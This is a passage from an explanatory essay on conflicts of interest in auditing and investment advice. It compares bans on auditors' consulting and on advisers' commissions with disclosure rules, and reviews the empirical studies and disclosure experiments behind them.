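| Legal services | Banned, along with expert services unrelated to the audit | Banned for general counsel, negotiation and advocacy in disputes |
| Payroll | No separate entry | Banned |
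| Tax work | Mostly allowed with approval | Largely banned, but a member state may allow some of it |
| Limit on fees for allowed services | None | 70% of the average audit fee |

FindLaw summarises the detailed rules that the SEC adopted under the act in January 2003. The SEC allows auditors to provide bookkeeping, systems, valuation, actuarial and internal audit services if it is reasonable to conclude that they will not have to audit the results. This exception does not cover management functions, because the objection to them does not depend on whether the auditor later checks the work.

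Under these rules the retailer has to buy its stock software from another firm.

Tax work is the main service that American auditors can still sell to their audit clients. It carries some of the same risks, since an auditor may have given the advice behind the tax figure it has to check. But tax and audit work draw on many of the same records, and companies have long bought them together. The PCAOB restricted the most worrying cases in 2005. An audit firm may no longer sell an audit client aggressive tax schemes, charge it a fee that depends on the tax saved, or do personal tax work for the managers who oversee its accounts.

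The company's audit committee, made up of directors who are not its managers, must approve any permitted service in advance. A small exception covers work that the company did not recognise as a non-audit service at the time, if it comes to no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year. The committee can refuse the work, and it may understand the conflict better than most shareholders do. The ban was added to the disclosure rule, so companies must still publish what they pay their auditor, now under the headings of audit, audit-related, tax and other.

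The 2003 rules also bar accounting firms from paying audit partners for selling other services to the companies they audit. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years.

A list of banned services can't stop the permitted ones from making a firm afraid to lose a client, so Europe also caps the fees for permitted services. The cap applies once a firm has sold other services to an audit client for three years in a row. If the retailer paid an average of $2 million a year for its audits over that period, the firm could sell it at most $1.4 million of permitted services in the next year. Enron's $27 million was 108% of its audit fee. But a large audit fee still allows large fees for other services, and the cap doesn't stop the audit fee itself from influencing the auditor. European companies must also change audit firms after ten years, although member states can extend this.

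### Did consulting fees make audits worse?

The fee disclosures of 2001 let researchers compare companies that bought many non-audit services from their auditors with companies that bought few. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the studies used different proxies for it.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, collected about 3,000 proxy statements from the first half of 2001. On average, about half of the auditors' fees were for non-audit work. Where that share was larger, companies more often showed two signs that managers had manipulated profits. Their profits exactly met or barely beat analysts' forecasts, or they had large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and its cash flow, and the discretionary part is what a statistical model of the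 business cannot explain. Share prices also fell slightly when companies revealed high non-audit fees, so some investors may have trusted the accounts less.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis with fees from the same year and got a different result. A company's performance affects its accruals even if nobody manipulates them. After adjusting for this, they found no link between the share of fees that came from non-audit work and either accruals that raised profits or narrowly beaten forecasts.

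DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a measure that the auditor controls, the going-concern opinion. Auditors must issue one when they doubt that a company will survive the next year, and managers dislike them because they can scare off lenders. In a sample of 1,158 financially distressed companies, the researchers found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to issue this opinion. They suggested that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than lost fees. However, distressed companies are often small, and the biggest consulting contracts were with large companies like Enron.

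*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) is the study that bears most directly on the ban. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, so it is fairly direct evidence that the auditor missed something. The study compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not, using a breakdown of fees by service.

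| Service from the auditor | Link with restatements |
|---|---|
| Financial information systems | No significant increase |
| Internal audit | No significant increase |
| Tax | Fewer restatements |
| Unspecified other services | More restatements in some tests |

Congress banned systems design and internal audit, neither of which predicted restatements here, and left tax work legal. The tax result supports leaving it legal. It may mean that auditors learn useful things from tax work, though careful companies might also be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditor.

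All of these studies have a basic problem because companies choose how much consulting to buy. A retailer that is merging with a rival or replacing its computers needs more advice, and its accounts are also harder to get right. It would have high consulting fees and more errors even if its auditor were completely independent. The bias can also run the other way if well-run companies buy more advice.

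Two real effects could also cancel out. Suppose a consulting contract makes auditors reluctant to report errors, so they leave two more in every 100 unreported, but what they learn from the contract helps them find and report two more. A study would show no overall effect on reported errors, despite the real threat to independence. That result would still matter to someone deciding on a ban, because a ban would remove the knowledge as well as the threat.

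Fees are also an imprecise measure of what the auditor has at stake. A $5 million contract might bring in little profit, and an auditor who has sold no consulting yet may be lenient in the hope of selling some next year.

Comparing audits before and after 2002 does not solve these problems. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that earnings manipulation through accruals rose from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and fell afterwards. As it fell, managers turned more to other methods, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target, which an auditor has little power to stop. The ban on consulting may have contributed little to the fall, because the act also created the PCAOB and made chief executives certify their accounts, and Andersen's collapse had just frightened other auditors.

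The PCAOB's 2005 tax restrictions allow a cleaner comparison because they affected some companies much more than others. Lennox (2016) found that the affected companies bought far less tax work from their auditors, but their audits did not improve relative to those of other companies, as measured by misstatements and going-concern opinions. This is some of the better evidence that removing a service may not improve audits, but it covers only tax, and the services on the Section 201 list may be more dangerous.

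The evidence that selling consulting makes audits worse is weaker than the evidence against self-referral, where doctors ordered more services after acquiring a stake in the businesses that provided them. This may be partly because bad audits are harder to measure, since they may stay hidden for years, while doctors' orders are easy to count.

### The case against the ban

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano reviewed the early research and concluded that most studies found no harm from non-audit services and that Congress had acted without good evidence. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, had made a similar complaint about the SEC's rule of 2000. It argued that the SEC had failed to separate auditing from most consulting because it lacked evidence, and had then achieved much the same result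 by using fee disclosure to discourage companies from buying both from the same firm.

This argument has some merit, but researchers could hardly have produced good evidence before 2001, when most companies did not publish their fees. The SEC's second goal, investor confidence, also gives it a reason to act where bias is unproven. But that reason could justify banning almost anything investors dislike, and the price reaction that Frankel and colleagues found was small.

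Critics also say that the ban wastes knowledge. A firm that has installed a company's software knows where the software is likely to fail, while a separate auditor has to learn the system at the company's expense. Kinney and colleagues' tax result fits this argument, but they found no significant benefit from systems work or internal audit. The firm that installed the software may also be the least willing to call it faulty.

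Audit fees rose steeply after 2002. Much of the increase probably came from another part of the act, which gave auditors more work by requiring them to examine companies' internal controls. Some firms may also have underpriced audits before the ban to win consulting contracts. If so, part of the increase just removed a discount that depended on the conflict.

The complaint about the choice of auditor is harder to answer. Four firms now audit nearly all of the largest American companies. A global bank might use one as its auditor, another to run its financial systems and a third for valuations. If it wanted to change auditors, only the fourth could start at once, and that firm may not have the right specialists. The GAO reported in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that 82% of the Fortune 1000 companies it surveyed thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from.

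A company can prepare by ending consulting contracts before it looks for a new auditor, though this may be expensive. Earlier mergers and the loss of Andersen, more than the ban, caused the shortage of large firms. Still, a ban is a greater burden where few advisers can do the work, and regulators continue to hear complaints about the lack of choice. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, had just heard from an audit committee that felt it had no choice of auditor.

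### Rules and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The American list has not changed, but the SEC is reviewing the rules around it. The NYSSCPA, New York's association of accountants, notes that the SEC last eased its independence rules in 2020. Hohl wants to update the staff's published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB on its independence standards, and then perhaps revisit the SEC's own rules. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, says a proposal could come next year at the earliest.

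Hohl denied in June that the SEC wants to weaken auditor independence. He said that private equity investment in accounting firms and the spread of AI raise new questions, and that the rules have to work in current conditions. A month earlier he was firmer about the PCAOB, whose temporary standards are more than twenty years old and conflict with newer SEC rules. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Removing duplicate standards would not legalise the services that Congress banned in Section 201, which only Congress can repeal.

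The drop in enforcement is clearer than the change in the rules. In *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, Forman and Karageorge (2026) counted 39 actions by the SEC and PCAOB in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The SEC brought only two, both alleging breaches of its independence rules. The PCAOB brought 37, of which 8% (about three) alleged ethics or independence violations, compared with 19% (about nine a year) in the three previous years.

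*2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld and Jensen, 2026) reports that the SEC brought no actions against audit firms in 2025. The counts may differ because Forman and Karageorge also include actions against individual accountants. We can't tell from the low numbers whether auditors broke the rules less often or regulators looked less hard for violations. Some independence cases also don't involve consulting. For example, Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions former BF Borgers partner* describes a partner who broke the rotation rule by leading the same company's audit for a sixth year.

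The signals since then have been mixed. The PCAOB cut its 2026 enforcement budget by 15%. In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the board to pay more attention to independence at firms owned by private equity. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) explains that in June the board proposed relaxing new quality control standards for audit firms, including a requirement that the largest firms involve someone from outside the firm in overseeing their audits. In August, the SEC announced a new enforcement unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct.

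### The client still pays

Even if every audit firm obeyed Section 201, companies would still choose and pay their own auditors. Before 2002, managers often made the choice. The act gave that choice to the audit committee, which weakens managers' influence over the auditor, but the committee's members are still directors of the company being audited.

Enron shows how a client can use this power without mentioning consulting. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from its work for the company. The audit fee alone could have been reason enough for Andersen to give in. Moore and colleagues' finding that affiliation sways judgment also applies to an auditor who sells only audits.

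The best test of the client-pays conflict comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator. Randomly chosen plants were each assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system made auditors much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and its plants polluted less.

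Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay and how much from the repeat measurements. Auditing a company's accounts also takes more judgment than measuring pollution. But the plants were randomly assigned to a system rather than choosing one, which removes the problem that weakens the fee studies. The experiment also suggests that changing who hires and pays an auditor can matter in a market where nobody sells consulting.

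Section 201 also leaves the firms free to consult for companies they do not audit. Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers sold or spun off consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, and later built new ones. Auditing now brings in less than half the revenue of each of the four largest firms. In 2023 Ernst & Young, now EY, abandoned a plan to split its audit and consulting businesses. A partner who audits the retailer can no longer sell it software, but her firm earns most of its money from other services and may hope to advise the retailer once the audit contract ends.

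## One profession under both rules: commissions in investment advice

In many countries, the firms that make funds, pensions and annuities pay commissions to the advisers who recommend them, much as companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. Commissions give advisers a stake in what their clients buy. Some countries let advisers take commissions if they disclose them and others ban them, so investment advice allows a more direct comparison of the two rules than medicine or auditing does.

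Suppose a saver has $100,000 and her adviser is choosing between two funds that hold the same shares. The first fund charges 0.5% a year and pays the adviser nothing. The second charges 1.5% a year and pays the adviser $3,000 for the sale. If the shares return 5% a year before charges, the saver will have about $155,300 after ten years in the first fund and about $141,100 in the second, so she loses about $14,200 for the adviser to earn the $3,000 commission.

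She never gets a bill for the $3,000, because the fund company recovers it through the annual charge. *Retail Distribution Review* (2018), a briefing by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that many British savers may have thought this kind of advice was free. It also reports mixed evidence across product types on whether commissions biased advice.

### Eliminate or expose: the American rule

American law distinguishes investment advisers from brokers. Advisers sell advice, usually for a fee, while brokers sell securities, usually for a commission, and may give advice along with the sale. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers advisers but leaves out brokers whose advice is incidental to their sales and who charge nothing extra for it.

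Leading advisers of the time favored something close to a ban. One of their associations had a code under which advisers should be paid only through direct charges to clients. Congress did not go that far. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that Congress had meant "to eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts of interest, wording that leaves room for either a ban or a disclosure rule.

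The case concerned an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the publisher bought shares, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. The SEC asked for an order to make the publisher disclose this. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the publisher meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that concealing the practice operated as a fraud on clients even if the publisher sincerely believed in its recommendations.

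The SEC had asked only for disclosure, which the Court called a "mild prophylactic". The Court did not decide whether advisers should be allowed to trade in shares they recommend.

Disclosure may be unusually effective in a case like this. A subscriber who knows that the publisher is about to sell has less reason to buy, and if enough subscribers don't buy, the price doesn't rise and the publisher makes no profit. It is harder to eliminate the profit from a commission this way, because the fund company pays it on every sale, however well the client understands it.

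Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), advisers must eliminate each conflict or disclose it fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. The disclosure must be specific. For example, an adviser that already receives payments from a fund company can't write that it "may" receive them.

The standard for consent is looser. A client can consent implicitly, by hiring the adviser or staying after the disclosure. The adviser does not have to check that the client understood the disclosure, but it can't rely on her consent if it knew or should have known that she didn't. This standard falls short of informed consent as Davis described it.

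Consent also does not release the adviser from the duty to act in the client's best interest. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary saver, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until they can explain it.

Brokers have had a similar rule since June 2020. *Regulation best interest*, in the government's online eCFR text (current as of August 2026), requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation and to disclose the material facts about their conflicts in writing. Their other duties depend on the conflict.

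| Conflict | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Any conflict connected with a recommendation | The firm earns more from some funds than from others | Disclose or eliminate it |
| An incentive for the individual broker to put herself or the firm first | She earns a higher commission on one fund | Disclose and mitigate it |
| A restricted menu | The firm sells only its own funds | Disclose it, and prevent it from leading to recommendations that put the firm first |
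| Contests, quotas, bonuses and prizes for selling particular securities within a limited period | A holiday for whoever sells the most of one annuity this month | Eliminate it |

Only the last row describes a ban. If the saver's adviser is a broker, the $3,000 commission belongs in the second row, so the broker's firm needs a policy that weakens the incentive. The firm could pay brokers the same amount for similar funds, but the rule does not prescribe a method.

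The broker also needs a reasonable basis to believe that the fund she recommends is in the saver's best interest, taking its cost into account. She could hardly defend recommending the second fund when the first holds the same shares. But real products are rarely identical, and a broker can usually point to a difference that might justify the higher price.

### What the client receives

The main document for an ordinary client is the relationship summary, or Form CRS. The SEC's *Form CRS Relationship Summary; Amendments to Form ADV* limits it to two pages, or four for a firm that acts as both broker and adviser. It covers the firm's services, fees, conflicts, legal duties and disciplinary history. A broker must deliver it no later than the first recommendation, and an adviser must deliver it by the time the client enters the contract. If the firm delivers it on paper with other documents,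 the summary goes on top.

The summary describes the firm rather than the recommendation, so the saver may have to read other documents or ask questions to learn what her adviser earns from the second fund. The form suggests questions to ask, including how much of a $10,000 investment would go to fees and costs, according to COMPLY, a compliance company. Even with an answer, she still has to find out what other funds cost, guess how much the commission influenced the advice, and decide whether to follow it.

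Tests of a draft of the form in 2018 suggest that this is a lot to expect of investors. RAND surveyed 1,816 people for the SEC, and nearly 90% thought the form would help them make informed decisions. But in interviews, participants had not absorbed what they read, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. The interviews deserve more weight because the survey was not designed to test comprehension objectively, as the Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing* pointed out.

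Financial Advisor's *Individual Investors Mystified By SEC's Best Interest Disclosures, Study Finds* describes another set of interviews. Most participants understood that payments gave firms an incentive to recommend certain products, but few saw that they themselves might get worse recommendations as a result. One investor thought the list of conflicts was a list of things the firm was not allowed to do.

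The SEC changed the form before adopting it, so the current version may work better. But the SEC's *Staff Statement Form CRS Disclosures* (2021) reports that many firms still used wording from the draft, which made it harder to compare firms.

### Stricter duties and annuity sales

In the United States, advisers who sell the same product can owe their clients different duties, and researchers have used this difference to study the effects of a stricter duty. Much of the research concerns annuities, which are insurance contracts people buy for retirement and which often pay advisers high commissions.

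Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, compared annuity sales on either side of state borders. Courts in some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty to the client, while courts in others do not. The researchers found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $250 on $100,000.

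Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied the Labor Department's 2016 attempt to impose a national fiduciary duty on brokers who advised on retirement savings. Sales of variable annuities with high expenses fell by 52%, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. A general loss of interest in annuities would not explain why buyers turned away from the expensive ones in particular.

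These results are about stricter duties, not bans, because brokers held to either duty could still earn commissions under some conditions. They suggest that a rule can improve recommendations without entirely removing the broker's financial stake.

A federal appeals court struck down the 2016 rule in 2018. The department tried again in 2024 with a rule that would have covered many one-off recommendations, such as advice to move money out of a workplace plan. Two federal judges in Texas suspended that rule before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeal in November 2025, so the rule is not in force in 2026. As a result, an adviser who makes a single recommendation about retirement savings is often not a fiduciary under the department's definition, though the SEC's rules still apply if the recommendation involves securities.

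### The British ban

Britain banned commissions as part of the Retail Distribution Review, which its financial regulator began in 2006. Most of the new rules took effect at the end of 2012. The regulator's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports in its *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* that the reform stopped product providers from paying commissions to advisers and to the online platforms that sell funds. The reform also raised the minimum qualifications for advisers and made their charges clearer.

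Advisers now agree their fees with clients in advance. The client can pay directly or let the provider deduct the fee from the investment. The ban did not apply to mortgages or life cover, and advisers could keep collecting commissions on many investments they had sold before 2013.

Many advisers charge a percentage of the money they look after, so they still have a stake in some of their advice. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns £500 a year if a client invests £50,000, and nothing if the client uses the money to pay off a mortgage. But the adviser's fee is the same whichever fund the client chooses, so the ban removed the incentive to favor particular products. A similar problem arose with pension transfers, where some advisers earned a fee only if the client gave up a guaranteed pension. The FCA banned most of these arrangements in 2020.

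The FCA commissioned an early evaluation, Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review* (2014). Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, reports that the evaluation found that sales fell for products that had paid higher commissions and rose for products that had paid little or nothing. One would expect this shift if commissions had been influencing advice.

The effect on cost is less clear. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, but advisers had probably raised their charges for some clients. Suppose a fund used to charge 1.5% a year and pass 0.5% to the adviser. If the fund now charges 1% and the adviser charges 0.5%, the client pays the same total. If the adviser charges 0.75%, the client pays more, though the advice may be better.

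Clients mostly seem to have accepted the visible fees. According to Professional Adviser, Europe Economics found little evidence that many had become unwilling to pay for advice, and found that people choosing an adviser cared more about trust and reputation than cost. This helps explain why advisers could raise their charges.

### Small savers

Critics of bans worry most about people with little money. Suppose it costs an adviser £1,500 to take on a new client. A fee covering that would take 1% of a £150,000 saver's money but 15% of a £10,000 saver's. A 3% commission would bring in £4,500 from the first saver and £300 from the second. The profit on the first could cover the loss on the second, though the adviser would still have little reason to spend much time on the smaller account. Small savers may therefore often have lost a short sales conversation rather than full advice.

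The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) contains evidence on both sides. About 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017, and the share satisfied with it had risen from 48% to 56%. But the average client had more than £150,000 under advice. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 54% had received no formal support with investment decisions in the previous year, and 37% held everything in cash.

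Those figures do not show how many people lost access to advice because of the ban. The comparison starts in 2017, more than four years after the ban, and 67% of people who had not sought full advice thought they did not need it. The FCA also found that advice firms faced little competitive pressure to offer cheaper services. Automated advice was a possible substitute, but only 1.3% of adults had used it in the previous year.

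The number of advisers did not collapse either. It was 35,000 in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*. But this count misses advisers who left before 2012 because of the coming rules, and Money Management reports that advisers had about four years to prepare. Several large banks also cut back their advice to ordinary customers around this time. An academic review, *The retail distribution review*, concluded that the reform had reduced commission bias but was failing many consumers, who faced what others have called an "advice gap".

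Whether the gap does harm depends on what people do without advice. In an illustration the FCA used in its research, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. If a biased adviser had put the money in a fund that cost an extra 1% a year, the saver would still have finished with about £20,000. So for someone whose alternative is cash, conflicted advice can be better than none. But the example overstates the usual gain from investing because it starts during a financial crisis. Bad advice can also cost far more than 1% a year.

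### The Netherlands and Australia

Two other countries introduced bans at almost the same time, with different boundaries.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | End of 2012 | 2013 for complex products, 2014 for investment services | July 2013 |
| What the ban covers | Commissions on advised sales of investments | Commissions on mortgages, life insurance and investments, including investments sold without advice | Payments that could reasonably be expected to influence advice to ordinary clients |
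| Main exceptions | Mortgages, life cover, many older sales | Insurance such as car and home cover | General insurance, much life insurance and, until 2021, many older arrangements |
| Adviser's pay | Fee agreed with the client | Fee from the client | Fee from the client, plus capped commissions on life insurance |

Under the Dutch rules, banks and insurers that advise on their own products must also charge customers separately for the advice. Otherwise a bank could hide the cost of its advice in the price of its mortgages and appear cheaper than an independent adviser who sends a bill.

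Exceptions to Australia's ban allowed many commissions to continue for years. Advisers kept collecting payments on old sales until January 2021, when these payments ended following a recommendation from a public inquiry into misconduct in the financial industry. Advisers who sell life insurance can still take up to 60% of the first year's premium and up to 20% of the premium in each later year.

The number of Australian advisers fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to below 16,000 in 2023. The fall began more than five years after the ban took effect, so it is hard to attribute to the ban. By then, the government had introduced an exam and higher education standards, and the large banks had started to leave the business after the inquiry. The end of payments on old sales probably pushed out some advisers too.

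### Europe's partial ban

Since 2018, European Union law has banned commissions for portfolio managers and for advisers who call themselves independent. Other advisers may take commissions if they disclose them and the payments improve the service to the client. Consumer groups wanted a full ban. *The case for banning commissions* (2019), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, cited mystery shopping exercises in which advisers often made recommendations that did not suit the client. It also cited a study for the British regulator which found that, before Britain banned commissions, providers had competed mainly through what they paid advisers.

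The European Commission considered a full ban for its Retail Investment Strategy of May 2023. In its own assessment, it favored a ban on effectiveness, but it feared that one would suddenly disrupt countries where banks give most of the advice and commissions pay for it. It proposed a ban only on commissions for sales without advice, with a review after three years. This distinction has some logic, because commissions on those sales can't be paying for advice.

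The European Parliament and the member states both removed even the partial ban from their versions of the proposal in 2024. The political agreement they reached in December 2025 leaves commissions legal, with tighter conditions and clearer disclosure. The Netherlands can keep its national ban, so Europe will continue to have both kinds of rule.

### What the comparison can show

The best evidence that a ban changes advice is that British advisers sold fewer of the products that used to pay them the most. Better qualifications might improve advice in general, but they do not obviously explain this shift. Still, these products were often expensive, and better-trained advisers might have avoided them anyway.

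The fall in product prices is weaker evidence. In the United States, which had no ban, the average charge on money in stock mutual funds more than halved between 1996 and 2023. Savers moved to cheap index funds, and many advisers switched from commissions to fees without being legally required to. British prices would probably have fallen somewhat without a ban too.

The effect on access is the hardest to measure, because other reforms also changed the supply of advice and the demand for it. From 2015, Britain let people over 55 withdraw their pension savings freely, which gave many a new reason to see an adviser. The later rise in the number of people taking advice could therefore hide a loss of access caused by the ban. In Australia, the exam and the banks' departure could make the ban look more damaging than it was. Still, the contrast between the two countries suggests that a ban need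 not make the number of advisers collapse.

A better test would compare products within one country. British advisers can still earn commissions on life cover but not on new investments, and both went through the same decade of market changes. If advisers steered clients towards expensive insurance but not expensive funds, better training would be a less plausible explanation for the difference. The FCA left insurance out of its 2020 evaluation, so it could not make this comparison.

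## What disclosure does to advisers and recipients

Experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure better than comparisons of national reforms can. Researchers give two groups of advisers the same conflict of interest, disclose it to the recipients in only one group, and compare the results.

Supporters of disclosure expect recipients to discount the advice, and expect advisers who foresee this to be more careful or avoid the conflict. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) accept that disclosure would probably work if everyone were perfectly rational and informed. Their experiments suggest that it often fails with real people, though two of them later found that it can help when advisers can decline the conflict.

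### The coin-jar experiment

Much of this research responds to an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes it in full. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one either an adviser or an estimator. The task was to guess the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06.

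Advisers, who knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and wrote down their own estimates. Neither side knew who the other was.

Estimators earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they also wanted an accurate estimate, and estimators learned this from a note. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. In one group with this conflict, estimators read a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on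 a high estimate, while the other group got no note.

The researchers also paid advisers up to $2 for an accurate private estimate of each jar. Comparing the advice with these estimates shows how far it departed from what the advisers believed.

| Average across the six jars | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
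| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed. When the note disclosed the conflict, that gap grew to about $7.10. Estimators who saw the note set their estimates about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, but the advice itself had risen by $4. Estimators therefore did worse after the disclosure, while advisers did better.

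Two problems complicate these results. The jars held $18.16 on average, and people with no reason to exaggerate tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the truth. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off than without disclosure. The differences in earnings also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though they passed it when the researchers recalculated the earnings as if each jar held what the advisers without a conflict thought it held.

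The researchers announced the true values in the last three rounds, but this did not help the estimators. Three rounds may have been too few for them to learn much.

### Why the advice got worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour and test each of them.

In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice to offset the discounting they expect from recipients. For example, an estate agent who wants a buyer to value a house at $220,000 says $240,000 if she expects the buyer to take $20,000 off whatever she says. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that this is not entirely logical, because an agent who gains from a higher figure could have said $240,000 before anyone disclosed anything. They also found that many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller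 group exaggerated less because they expected recipients to dismiss obviously inflated advice. Supporters of disclosure hope for this second effect.

Moral licensing means that advisers feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned the recipient. In the test of this idea, participants judged it less unethical to deliberately mislead someone if a disclosure came first. This is evidence about moral judgments, but it does not show how much of the extra exaggeration came from moral licensing.

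The 2011 paper also includes a repeat of the main experiment with house prices, which people guess more accurately than the value of coins in a jar. Cain reports that 261 people took part, and that the four houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Estimators had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house. Advisers also had the tax assessment and the prices of similar homes nearby. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand so that the estimator would notice it.

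On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict about $255,000. This time the estimators discounted significantly more after a disclosure, and the discounting tended to make their estimates more accurate. They still didn't discount enough to offset the worse advice, and they earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict.

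### Why recipients discount too little

Insufficient discounting means recipients correct for the bias, but not by enough. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Each student first said whether the answer was above or below a suggested figure, which was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or got only a vague warning. The students' answers followed the suggested figures, and which warning they read made no significant difference. Every group got some warning, so the experiment shows only that a specific warning worked no better than a vague one.

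Recipients also have to guess how much an adviser's stake influences the advice. Many people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they may see no need to discount advice from someone they consider honest. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts could influence doctors in general, but few thought gifts could influence their own doctor.

Disclosure can increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about the disclosure.

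### Pressure to comply

Recipients who distrust the advice may still follow it, because declining could seem like an insult to the adviser. Suppose the doctor with the scanner tells her patient that she owns half of it. If the patient then asks to have the scan elsewhere, the doctor may feel accused of putting money first. Before the disclosure, the patient could have asked for another clinic without implying that.

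Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), tested this with 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. In each pair, a chooser picked one of two dice to roll for a prize, and an adviser recommended a die and watched the chooser decide. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. Choosers had the full list of prizes, so they could see for themselves which die was better.

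When the adviser kept the conflict quiet, 42% of choosers picked die B, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Advisers also recommended die B slightly more often in the disclosure group, but this doesn't explain the difference. Among choosers whose advisers recommended die B, 53% followed the advice without a disclosure and 81% with one. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser.

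The researchers call part of this pressure the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favor. Advisers had to write "it is in my interest that you choose die B", and this wording probably made the effect stronger. The stakes were also low, since most prizes were snacks or $5 vouchers. People might be less obliging about surgery or their savings.

The other part is insinuation anxiety, the fear that refusing the advice will signal distrust. In one study, participants playing patients listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Those who heard the doctor disclose a financial interest trusted him less, but also said they would feel more uncomfortable turning him down, because that might suggest he was corrupt. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that this fear persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law,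 and whether the conflict was big or small. It was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

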